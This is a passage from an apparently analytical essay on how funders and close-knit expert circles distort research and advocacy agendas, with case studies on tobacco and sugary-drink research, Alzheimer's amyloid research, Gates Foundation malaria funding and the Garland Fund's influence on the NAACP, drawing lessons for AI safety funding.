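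Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* quotes Fabbri's examples. Medical companies tend to pay for research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies typically pay for studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, and less often for studies of whole diets. In another study by Fabbri and colleagues, 40% of the projects that the food industry sponsored dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% with highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and each project may have been excellent, but a health minister who consulted them would find four times as many on exercise as on processed food and might set priorities accordingly.

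Tobacco companies used the same approach through the Center for Indoor Air Research, which they founded in 1988. Bero reports that from 1989 to 1993 the center awarded about $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a board of scientific advisers, and 70% of these projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives themselves reviewed another $4.0 million worth of projects, almost two-thirds of which were about second-hand smoke. Bero suggests that the board-reviewed projects gave the industry credibility and drew attention away from smoking. Scientific review could not prevent this because the reviewers judged each project on its merits and had no say over which topics the projects as a whole left out.

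### Distortion in a good cause

All of these funders had something to sell, so their behaviour might be weak evidence about charities or researchers who want to prevent a disaster. But in 2010 Mark Cope and David Allison described a bias among people with no product to protect, which they called "white hat bias", the distortion of research in the service of what people may see as righteous ends.

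Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?* quotes an analysis of the papers that cited two studies of sugary drinks and body weight. Each study had some statistically significant results and some that were not, so anyone citing it could choose which to mention. For one study, 84.3% of the citing papers exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks helps with obesity, 3.5% understated it, and 12.7% described the overall findings accurately. For the other, 66.7% exaggerated the evidence, none understated it, and 33% were accurate.

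Careless reading would produce some errors in both directions, but almost all of these errors favoured the view that sugary drinks are harmful, which suggests a shared preference. Two studies on one subject cannot show how common this is, although Cope and Allison found a similar pattern in research on breastfeeding. The charge was also useful to the drinks industry, whose trade body, the American Beverage Association, publicised it.

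Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues (2018), in *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research*, argued that the serious bias came from industry. In their review, 82% of independent studies reached a strong or qualified conclusion that sugary drinks harm health, compared with 7% of industry-related ones. Their co-author Cara Ebbeling had led one of the two studies whose citations Cope and Allison checked.

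A gap of that size shows that conclusions are correlated with funding, but not which group is wrong. Industry scientists may play down the harm, independent scientists may exaggerate it, or both may be true. The citation counts avoid this problem because they compare each claim with the study it describes. They show that many scientists exaggerated this evidence, but not that sugary drinks are harmless.

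Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* gives a later example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 437 articles that cited a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, 55.8% reported only benefits and 6.4% only harms. Hope for a treatment may explain this just as well as moral conviction does, and if the trial found mainly benefits, even fair reporting would show some imbalance.

Ngo's charge concerns altruists, so the sugary drinks case is closer to it than the tobacco case. A researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone has a respectable reason to present an alarming result as more certain than it is, and colleagues who share the belief are less likely to object. White hat bias can also combine with selection, if a foundation that wants to prevent a disaster prefers to fund researchers who find that the danger is large.

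### Whether disclosure helps

The usual remedy is to make people disclose their interests. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. Barnes and Bero also recommended it, after finding that three-quarters of the articles on passive smoking included no funding source.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the person who receives advice. In the experiment, as AcaWiki's summary describes it, advisers examined jars of coins up close. Estimators saw the jars from a distance for ten seconds, heard the advice and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, while advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high. Some estimators were told about the advisers' incentive. They guessed higher than those who weren't told, so the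 warning left them worse off.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why the advice became more biased. Advisers may feel less obliged to hold back once the other person has been warned, and they may also exaggerate to offset the discount that the warning is likely to cause. In a hypothetical example, an adviser with a hidden bonus says that a jar containing $15 holds $20, and the estimator takes off $2 and guesses $18. After the bonus is disclosed, the adviser says $25, and the estimator, now more suspicious, takes off $5 but still guesses $20.

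People find it hard to discount enough because a number affects them even when they know it is worthless. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the sum as a date. They then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and their guesses leaned towards that date.

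Later experiments found more benefit from disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their clients got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure helped where professional norms required advisers to put clients first.

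Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so feedback exposed anyone who had gone outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers who had given bad advice were always punished if the client asked for a penalty. Church and Kuang acknowledged that real clients often cannot tell bias from bad luck. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-wrote the original experiment, but readers can check the objection against the experimental designs. Deck and Tracy also ran a coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

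Disclosure therefore seems to work best when people soon learn whether the advice was good, which is rarely possible with advice about future AI systems.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people felt pushed to follow advice after learning that their adviser had a conflict of interest, because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private. A grant panel could therefore have members vote in private after a colleague declares an interest.

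Disclosure helps people who study a whole field, even where it doesn't help the reader of a single article. The tobacco comparison and the Cochrane review both needed some record of who funded the research. But financial declarations don't cover white hat bias, so Catalog of Bias also recommends declaring advocacy positions, registering plans in advance, and having independent researchers repeat the analysis. Financial declarations also miss people who learned a method from an industry-funded teacher but never took industry money themselves.

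### Company money in AI research

The closest recent evidence about technology companies comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found that about half of the studies in leading journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, most of them undisclosed. Studies with ties also tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. This resembles the food industry's preference for research on exercise, but the association could also arise because researchers who are less interested in platform-wide features are more willing to work with companies.

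AI companies can also select researchers by controlling who gets access to their unreleased models. Access has the same effect as the extra experiments Holman and Bruner describe, because researchers who have it can publish results that others cannot. A company that gave the most access to teams whose tests usually found its models safe would bias the published evidence without asking anyone to alter a result. One could measure the effect by comparing company-funded and independent tests of the same model, as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. The company would have to give both teams the same access, including the team it expected to be more critical.

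## Alzheimer's and malaria research: close circles and dominant funders

Unlike the tobacco and drug companies, the two main funders discussed here had no products to sell. Academic Alzheimer's research in the United States depends mostly on public money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and in the 2000s malaria research came to depend heavily on a charity, the Gates Foundation. Scientists in both fields complained that a close circle controlled the money and judged one another's work. Later trials tested some of the ideas these circles favoured, so we can ask separately whether rivals got a fair hearing and whether the favoured ideas were right.

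### The amyloid hypothesis

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had developed dementia in middle age. He found sticky plaques between the nerve cells, and tangles of protein. The plaques consist mainly of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid, and the tangles are made of another protein, tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of beta-amyloid starts the disease and leads to the tangles, the death of nerve cells and the loss of memory. If so, a drug that removed amyloid early enough should slow the decline.

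The best evidence for this came from genetics. From 1987, researchers traced a rare inherited form of the disease to mutations that affect amyloid, and carriers develop dementia before 65. Mice given such a mutation developed plaques and memory problems, and recovered some of their memory when researchers removed the amyloid. But most patients fall ill later in life and have none of these mutations. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, asks whether researchers moved too quickly from the inherited disease to the common one. Contrary evidence appeared as early as 1991, when a pathologist reported plaques in the brains of old people who had died without any sign of dementia.

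The concentration of money began before most of the genetic discoveries. APM Reports (2019) traces it to the 1970s, when the founder of the National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, persuaded Americans that senility was really Alzheimer's disease and that science could cure it. The biotech executive Raymond Tesi estimated that by 2015, 90% of public, charitable and company spending on Alzheimer's was based on the idea of reducing amyloid. Tesi was raising money for a rival approach, so his estimate may be high, but Yassine finds it striking that so much of the drug industry settled on the same strategy.

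### The accusation of a "cabal"

In 2019 Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news site, that the most influential Alzheimer's researchers had "systematically thwarted alternative approaches" (quoted in The Free Press). She had interviewed more than two dozen scientists with other ideas about the disease, and several called the leading group a "cabal". But Begley wrote that its members were not organised and sincerely believed that amyloid was the surest way to a drug.

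One of her examples was Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester, who in 1991 found the cold sore virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper on the finding before one accepted it. In 2004 Itzhaki applied for a fellowship meant for unconventional research. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but two were dismissive, and she did not get the fellowship. In 2010 a reviewer of another proposal objected that she had published few papers in the most respected journals, which had been rejecting her work.

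Reviewers can produce this result without coordinating. Suppose that a proposal fails if any one of four reviewers strongly dislikes it, and that 5% of reviewers strongly dislike a typical amyloid proposal while 30% strongly dislike a typical virus proposal. About 81% of the amyloid proposals would survive, but only 24% of the virus proposals, even though most reviewers had no strong objection to either.

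Other scientists described more direct pressure. Rachael Neve, who helped discover one of the genes that supported the amyloid hypothesis, said an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her funding from his institute. According to one industry scientist, drug company managers who backed an amyloid drug that failed could say that the leading academics had recommended it, an excuse they wouldn't have if they had backed something else. Deferring to the experts was therefore safer for each manager, even if it left the industry with too few alternatives.

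Paul Aisen, a prominent amyloid researcher, replied that reviewers had a duty to choose the most promising studies, and disagreed that more openness would have brought faster progress. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, another leader of the amyloid camp, blamed the neglect of other ideas on small NIH budgets from the 1980s through the 2000s, and denied any deliberate attempt to block rivals. But he told Begley that the field would have been further ahead if it had done broader research.

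Selkoe's admission is more informative than most of the complaints because it went against his own side. Scientists who lose grants usually think they deserved them, and we can't tell from Begley's interviews how many of the rejected proposals were good. At least one of the rejected ideas, that a virus contributes to Alzheimer's, did badly when researchers tested it. A team at Columbia University gave an antiviral drug or a placebo to 120 people with early Alzheimer's, and reported in 2025 that those on the drug had declined faster. The virus might still help to start the disease many years before symptoms appear. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis made the same argument about timing when their drugs failed.

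### The Lesné paper

Some critics also accused the field of building on fraud. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in Nature that a particular form of amyloid impaired memory in rats. The journalist Charles Piller revealed in 2022 that images in the paper appeared to have been manipulated, and Nature retracted it in 2024. *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer’s Cure*, an extract from Piller's book *Doctored*, presents this and other cases as a reason patients still lack a cure.

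The paper cannot explain why amyloid became dominant, since the genetic discoveries and many of the drug programmes came first. *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, from UsAgainstAlzheimer's, reports that Selkoe and Jeffrey Cummings complained that the journal Science had exaggerated the paper's effect on the field. They had reputations to defend, but a critic who thinks NIH wasted money on amyloid agreed with them on this point, saying in Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo* that the blame does not lie with "a single charlatan".

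One of the researchers whom Piller counts among the "cabal" defended the field in Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025). He wrote that nobody had replicated Lesné's result and that colleagues had doubted it in hallway conversations soon after it appeared, which he considers a sign that science corrects itself. Another researcher, Bart De Strooper, criticised the wider theory in print in 2012. But a student choosing a project, or a grant officer outside the circle, could not hear the hallway conversations, and several laboratories spent money trying to repeat the work.

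Alzforum also published a letter from 25 researchers who objected that Piller had discredited thousands of scientists because of a few. One of the 25, Malú Tansey, had told Begley that when she gave a talk about inflammation in the brain in 2002, a senior colleague stood up and said it had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Her experience fits the complaint that the field was hostile to rival ideas, but she evidently did not conclude that its research was fraudulent.

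### Whether the drugs work

Trials of amyloid drugs went badly for years. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the amyloid drug aducanumab because it did not appear to improve memory, according to Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments*. In 2022, Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) reports, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that patients taking lecanemab, an antibody that targets amyloid, had declined 27% less than patients on a placebo.

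The trial followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months and rated them on an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning, where higher scores are worse. The placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21. The difference of 0.45 points is 27% of the placebo group's decline, but only 2.5% of the scale. At the placebo group's rate of decline, it amounts to a delay of about five months. Brain scans showed swelling in about 13% of those on lecanemab and 2% of those on the placebo.

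In a trial of a second antibody, donanemab, with 1,736 participants, those who took the drug declined 0.70 points less on the same scale, a 29% reduction. Swelling appeared in 24% of them and 2% of the others. Most people with swelling in either trial had no symptoms, but the donanemab investigators linked three deaths to the treatment.

Researchers disagree about whether such benefits matter to patients. Cochrane's April 2026 review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants and concluded that the antibodies make little or no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months. Swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The manufacturers had funded all 17 trials, so any bias from their influence probably made the drugs look better than they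 are.

Many researchers objected to the averaging. Only two of the 17 trials tested drugs that doctors now use, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). If two drugs improved a score by 0.5 points and fifteen did nothing, the simple average would be 0.06 points, which doesn't match the effect of any of the drugs. Many of the failed drugs had also removed little amyloid, so their failure is little evidence of what happens when a drug removes a lot. This is a good reason not to judge lecanemab or donanemab by the average, but it doesn't show that their effects are large. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, pointed out that even the benefits seen in individual trials generally came to around 2% of the range of the tests.

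Both sides have had some encouragement since then. *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026) reports the World Alzheimer Report's conclusion that new drugs modestly slow early decline. Treating people before they have symptoms may be the better test of the hypothesis. A trial of donanemab that does this was still under way in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

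Meanwhile a drug aimed at tau, which had received far less attention, produced promising early results. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks, people on one of the tested doses of diranersen had declined 38% less than those who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. The trial was mid-stage, and Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*, notes that higher doses puzzlingly did no better. Success against tau would suggest that patients suffered because tau research was hard to fund for years, though it would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, in which amyloid sets off the tau tangles.

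So the amyloid researchers seem to have been partly right about the disease, even if they treated their rivals unfairly. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true. In an open field, experts might come to agree on it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so their agreement should raise the estimate to 80%. If the leaders can keep critics out, the experts might agree 60% of the time even when the theory is false, and their agreement should then raise the estimate only to about 57%. Suppression makes the consensus much weaker evidence for the theory, but it is no reason to go below 50%.

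Suppression of rivals would count against the amyloid theory itself only if defenders of false theories suppressed rivals more often than defenders of true ones. They may, since people with weak evidence have more to fear from critics. But people with strong evidence also lose patience with critics, and are more likely to think that funding the critics' work wastes money. The trials are therefore much better evidence about amyloid than anything Begley's witnesses experienced.

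### What happens when eminent scientists die

The Alzheimer's dispute is one case, and it attracted attention because the drugs kept failing. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for gatekeeping across the life sciences, using deaths as a natural experiment. It identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. If such scientists keep others out of their fields, more people should enter those fields after they die.

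Azoulay and colleagues defined each scientist's subfields with software that finds papers on similar topics from their titles, abstracts and keywords. It ignores who wrote or cited them, so it can find people who worked on the same questions without belonging to the same circle. This gave 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Their measure of the effect of a death is, in simplified form,

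effect = (papers after / papers before, where the scientist died) ÷ (papers after / papers before, where the scientist lived) − 1.

For example, if papers fell from 100 to 90 in the first group but from 100 to 83 in the second, the effect of the death would be an increase of about 8%. The comparison is necessary because activity in a subfield tends to rise and then fall even without a death.

After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The second group was much larger to begin with, and within five years its additional papers made up for the lost ones. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Their output rose most among the most influential papers, by about 38% for those that ended up in the top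 1% by citations.

The eminent scientists had seldom controlled access directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH panel that judged grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure. The increase was about 13% after the death of a scientist with above-median citations, and 4% after the death of one with fewer.

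Surviving colleagues may also have kept people out. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14% where few of the scientist's co-authors had sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more had. Growth was also weaker in subfields whose members mostly worked with one another, though that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because subfields with close-knit members may differ in other ways that affect who enters them.

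This kind of deterrence leaves little evidence. An investigator could read every rejected grant application in a subfield and find no unfair decision, because the people with different ideas never applied. Nikolaos Robakis, one of Begley's sources, described a young researcher who saw his grant applications fail and left Alzheimer's research for a safer subject. Someone who then surveyed the remaining researchers would find more agreement than before.

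However, the newcomers did not generally overturn what the dead scientists had believed. They also did not publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeping could help a young field by letting its members build on shared assumptions before they have to defend them.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria

In malaria research, the worry was about a single funder. According to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008), the Gates Foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on the subject since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. In the 1990s the yearly average had been $84 million.

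Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), described the effects of the Gates Foundation's funding in a memo to his director-general. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) made the memo public in the New York Times. Kochi called the money crucial, but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. He said each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He also feared that the Foundation would take over WHO's role in setting health policy.

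Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports that the Foundation rejected the argument. Some of its malaria grantees later defended it against a critical analysis of its grants in a letter to the Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They argued that the analysis undercounted recipients in poor countries because it left out organisations that received the money indirectly. Anybody could check that claim. But the letter also illustrates Kochi's difficulty, since the people who knew most about the grants were receiving them.

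Kochi was a combative official, and his dislike of the Foundation's plans may have influenced the memo. But he had demanded better evidence before he wrote it. In Bohannon's profile *Fighting Words From WHO’s New Malaria Chief*, written soon after Kochi took the job, he complained that without better science, malaria strategies would remain a matter of faith.

The Foundation changed what the field worked on. In 2007 Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, a goal that health officials had been cautious about, and Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* credits her with starting a field-wide shift. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* reports that researchers put more effort into vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. Such a vaccine might not protect the person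 who received it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that in March 2008 most experts thought even a protective vaccine was very distant, and that Kochi wanted to spend the money on mosquito nets instead.

The protective vaccines came sooner than those experts expected. WHO recommended one, RTS,S, for children in 2021 and another, R21, in 2023. Scientists at a drug company and the US Army had begun work on RTS,S in the 1980s, and the Foundation later helped pay for its large trials. In the main trial, four doses prevented about 36% of malaria cases in young children over four years. But Kochi had good reason to favour nets. Bhatt and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2015 that nets had prevented 68% of the cases averted through malaria control in Africa since 2000. No vaccine that only blocks transmission is in general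 use, and eradication remains far off.

One of Kochi's own examples also only partly supports his complaint. Scientists with Gates funding wanted to give infants regular doses of an old malaria drug. WHO staff doubted the evidence, and Kochi complained that the Foundation and its scientists had pressed them hard to change their minds. In 2008 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine judged the treatment worth pursuing, and in 2010 WHO recommended it for parts of Africa. The scientists he accused had a reasonable case, but the Institute of Medicine had reviewed it at the Foundation's request.

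## The NAACP and the Garland Fund: a donor and a movement's agenda

A dominant donor can change what activists work on, as well as what scientists study. Historians disagree about whether this happened to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organisation founded in 1909. In its early decades the NAACP worked mainly to stop lynching and mob violence. By the mid-1930s its main campaign was a series of lawsuits about schools, which led to Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregation in public schools. The Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, paid for the start of the campaign.

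In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the Fund used its money to pull the NAACP away from the problem its leaders thought most urgent. She calls this movement capture, which she defines as private funders using their influence to try to shape the agenda of vulnerable civil rights organisations. She expects it mostly when a group is young or short of money and has few other donors. Many AI safety groups are in that position. John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale who published a history of the Fund in 2025, thinks the NAACP's leaders did much of the steering themselves.

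### From lynching to lawsuits

The NAACP began a national campaign against lynching in 1916. It investigated killings, publicised them and lobbied Congress for a federal law, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate in 1922. In 1923 it won a Supreme Court case for twelve Black men whom an Arkansas court had condemned to death. The Court held that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair. Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the directors discussed violence, labour, education and voting. They discussed violence the most every year until 1931, and then discussion of education rose sharply.

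Rich donors thought the NAACP was too radical. According to Francis, no foundation had supported it before the Garland Fund did, and nobody had given it $1,000 or more. The Fund's money came from Charles Garland, a Harvard student who refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he thought private wealth was unjust. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and let a board of radicals and liberals give it away. Garland told the directors not to use the money to control the groups that received it. James Weldon Johnson, the only Black director, also ran the NAACP.

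The Fund's first grants to the NAACP paid for newspaper advertisements against lynching. In 1924 Johnson wrote a report on what else the Fund could do for Black Americans. He ranked the campaign against lynching first and legal defence second, followed by help for industrial workers and farmers, and finally a fair share of public school money.

In May 1929 the directors decided to stop taking applications and consider only projects sponsored by directors or their committees. The treasurer, Morris Ernst, had complained that they were paying for projects none of them felt strongly about. Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett made up the committee on Black Americans. That October they proposed a large campaign, mostly in the courts, for equal rights in schools, voting, railway travel and jury service. The smallest item in their budget was for work on lynching.

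| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | $3,365.50 granted | Advertisements against lynching |
| Mid-1920s | $5,000 granted | A study of school funding in the South by W. E. B. Du Bois, editor of the NAACP's magazine |
| October 1929 | About $300,000 proposed | Schools, voting, railways and juries, with $10,000 for lynching |
| May 1930 | $100,000 approved | Lawsuits over schools, railways, juries and residential segregation |
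| 1933 | $10,000 approved, half of what the committee requested | Lawsuits over schools and transport |

The 1930 plan was the first without a separate place for racial violence. Francis reconstructs its origins from letters between Ernst, Johnson and Walter White, who was taking over from Johnson at the NAACP. In January White sent Johnson a list of the NAACP's work for Black workers. It began with racial violence and left out education, which Francis reads as a quiet protest against the Fund's plans. In March Ernst told White that White's delay in sending cost estimates was hurting their chances. White complained to Johnson that the Fund already had the figures. Johnson advised him to find out what Ernst wanted, and added, "I think that the plans Morris wants included are the legalistic ones". White then asked Ernst to be specific and promised, "I will give you what you want". When he sent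 the draft, he told Ernst he had "no pride of authorship".

White was clearly deferring to a donor he needed to keep, but the letters are less clear about what the donor wanted. Nobody mentions schools or lynching in the passages Francis quotes, and the cases White names as ready to start were about voting, so these passages don't show that Ernst forced him to focus on schools.

The 1930 grant also did not commit the NAACP to schools alone. Francis's source for the decision to begin with unequal school funding is a document that Johnson wrote that June, a few weeks after the vote. The Depression then destroyed much of the Fund's wealth. White protested in 1933 that the shrinking budget was pushing out issues the NAACP cared about. The next year Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, judged that $10,000 was too little for national campaigns on both schools and transport,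 and dropped transport. So the donors' plan left out lynching, but the NAACP's own leaders helped choose schools from the issues that remained, partly because the money had run short.

### The NAACP's influence on the Fund

Francis says the Fund had two favourite causes, organised labour and education. But the education it preferred to fund was mostly for adult workers, along with radical newspapers and books. In draft chapters of his book, Witt (2020) shows that the directors had a policy of refusing grants for schoolchildren. They thought schools taught obedience, and that much richer foundations already supported Black schools. In January 1925 Baldwin told Du Bois that Black education was "a little out of our field".

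The Fund wanted to help the labour movement, and in August 1925 its directors agreed that no other force could end economic oppression. Baldwin had already opposed a request from the NAACP. Its white chair, Mary White Ovington, told him, "You are now keenly feeling your power." She wanted the Fund to support plans that Black Americans had made for themselves.

Johnson and Du Bois responded by presenting the NAACP's work as help for labour. White unions mostly excluded Black workers, whom employers could use to break strikes. Du Bois argued that any lasting effort to organise Black workers had to begin by exposing the state of Black schools, and the Fund paid for his study. Witt (2022) argues in the lecture *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that this is how a foundation suspicious of courts and uninterested in schools came to pay for lawsuits about schools.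 By 1929 the Fund's direct support for unions and strikes had failed badly, and its directors were looking for another way to help workers.

Witt's account also explains why lynching might have seemed less pressing. By the NAACP's count, lynchings fell from 61 in 1922 to 28 in 1923, and Johnson gave much of the credit to the advertisements. In 1926 the NAACP decided not to spend all of the Fund's grant against lynching and put part of it into savings. It would probably have found a use for the money if it had still seen lynching as its most urgent work. But lynchings rose again in 1930, the year the Fund approved a plan that left out lynching.

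Even the Fund's directors disagreed about what they wanted from the NAACP. They approved the 1930 grant by six votes to five. Baldwin, the most influential director, opposed it, as did the board's Communists, who wanted to support groups calling for Black self-determination in the South. If Johnson voted for the grant, as he presumably did, it would have failed without his vote. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, notes that insiders sponsored a growing share of the Fund's projects. Witt once argued that the NAACP had captured the Fund, but now thinks they changed each other.

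Historians also disagree about what the lawsuits were for. In *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center* (2025), the legal historian Risa Goluboff recalls that she took the 1931 report in which the lawyer Nathan Margold planned them as a sign that the NAACP cared relatively little about Black workers. Witt (2025) replies to that kind of reading in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, arguing that the lawsuits were meant to make it easier to organise Black workers by educating them, protecting them from violence and bringing tax money into their communities. NAACP leaders told the Fund the same thing, but they were asking for money from people who cared most about labour, so their applications are weak evidence of what they believed.

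Francis also disputes the view that the NAACP simply made a shrewd choice. She accepts that it needed money, but objects that historians have taken foundation officials' word for what Black leaders wanted. White and Johnson were dealing with white donors in a segregated country and could not safely refuse them. Du Bois, whom other historians credit with the idea of the schools campaign, had long distrusted white foundations that wanted a say in Black education. He was angry in 1930 when the Fund's grant left out his magazine, though Witt points out that he had written a twelve-page memorandum supporting the grant.

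### Telling capture from persuasion

Francis's definition of movement capture covers even a donor who only makes a good argument, since arguing is also an attempt to shape a group's agenda. To accuse a donor of something worse, one would have to show that the group changed course because of the money and would not have done so for the argument alone.

Private letters are useful evidence because the donor was not meant to read them. White's letter to Johnson suggests irritation and dependence, but it would be much stronger evidence if White had written that the schools campaign was a mistake. What a group wanted before it knew what the donor would fund is also useful evidence. Johnson had published articles about unfair school funding as early as 1915, so the idea did not come from the Fund. But in 1924 he still ranked it last of five, and that ranking is better evidence for Francis's argument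 than anything in the 1930 letters.

What a group does after the money runs out can also help show whether it believed in the work. The Fund paid barely $30,000 for the lawsuits in the end, about 3% of everything it spent, yet the NAACP and its lawyers kept the campaign going for two decades. They also didn't closely follow the advice of Margold, the Fund's expert, who had opposed suing for equal funding within segregated schools because it would take thousands of local cases. Houston still sued for equal teachers' salaries and equal facilities, and he also challenged segregation in higher education. This suggests that the NAACP's lawyers believed in the campaign and ran it in their own way.

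However, it can't show what would have happened without the grant. The grant helped the NAACP build up a legal department, and lawyers who have spent five years on schools have good reasons to carry on, whoever chose the subject. People can also come to believe in work they first took on for the money.

We don't know what the NAACP would have done with $100,000 and no conditions, because nobody made that offer. A foundation today could come closer to an answer by asking applicants to rank their plans before it announces its own priorities, then comparing those rankings with what they do after the grants arrive. It could also give money without conditions, as Garland first intended. In *What Money Can Do*, Dudziak (2025) hopes that today's rich will not copy the Fund, and prefers donors who give money away without a master plan.

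### Foundations and the later civil rights movement

The same question arose on a larger scale after Brown. Francis cites a 1969 study by Robert Allen, which argued that Ford Foundation grants moved the Congress of Racial Equality, a protest group, from Black power towards Black capitalism. In a later article, Francis and a co-author also see movement capture among California's farmworkers, whose leaders had relied on members' monthly dues and at first refused outside money.

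Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the movement as a whole in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), using records of foundation grants and protests from the 1950s to 1980. They found that grants mostly followed the protests, whereas grants should have come first if patrons had created the movement. The money went mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff. Herbert Haines had found in 1984 that moderate groups received more outside money as other groups became more radical.

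This timing shows that foundations did not start the protests, but they may still have tamed the movement afterwards. Jenkins and Eckert called this effect channelling. The grants strengthened groups that could lobby, sue and enforce the new civil rights laws, and did little for groups that organised marches and sit-ins. That could help the movement keep what it had won but leave it less able to make new demands. Mainstream foundations still seem to have similar preferences. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes them as favouring gradual change, expertise and the persuasion of elites over mass engagement.

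### The iron law of oligarchy

An older theory explains how a movement can drift from its aims without a donor's influence. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, who demanded democracy for everyone but were run by a small group of leaders. A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials. They learn the rules, run the newspapers and get to know one another, and soon the members can hardly replace them. The officials' wages and status depend on the party, so they avoid anything that might lead the government to shut it down, such as a general strike. Michels concluded that every large organisation ends up ruled by a few, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

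Sociologists use the term goal displacement for an organisation's drift from its founding aim towards its own survival and growth. Part of the NAACP's story fits this pattern. A handful of officials and donors settled the 1930 plan, and Francis thinks White gave in because he feared losing the Fund's support. But equal schooling served the NAACP's aim of equal rights, and suing Southern states over segregation was a risky choice for an organisation concerned with its own survival. The NAACP changed its priorities within its mission, a milder change than Michels had in mind.

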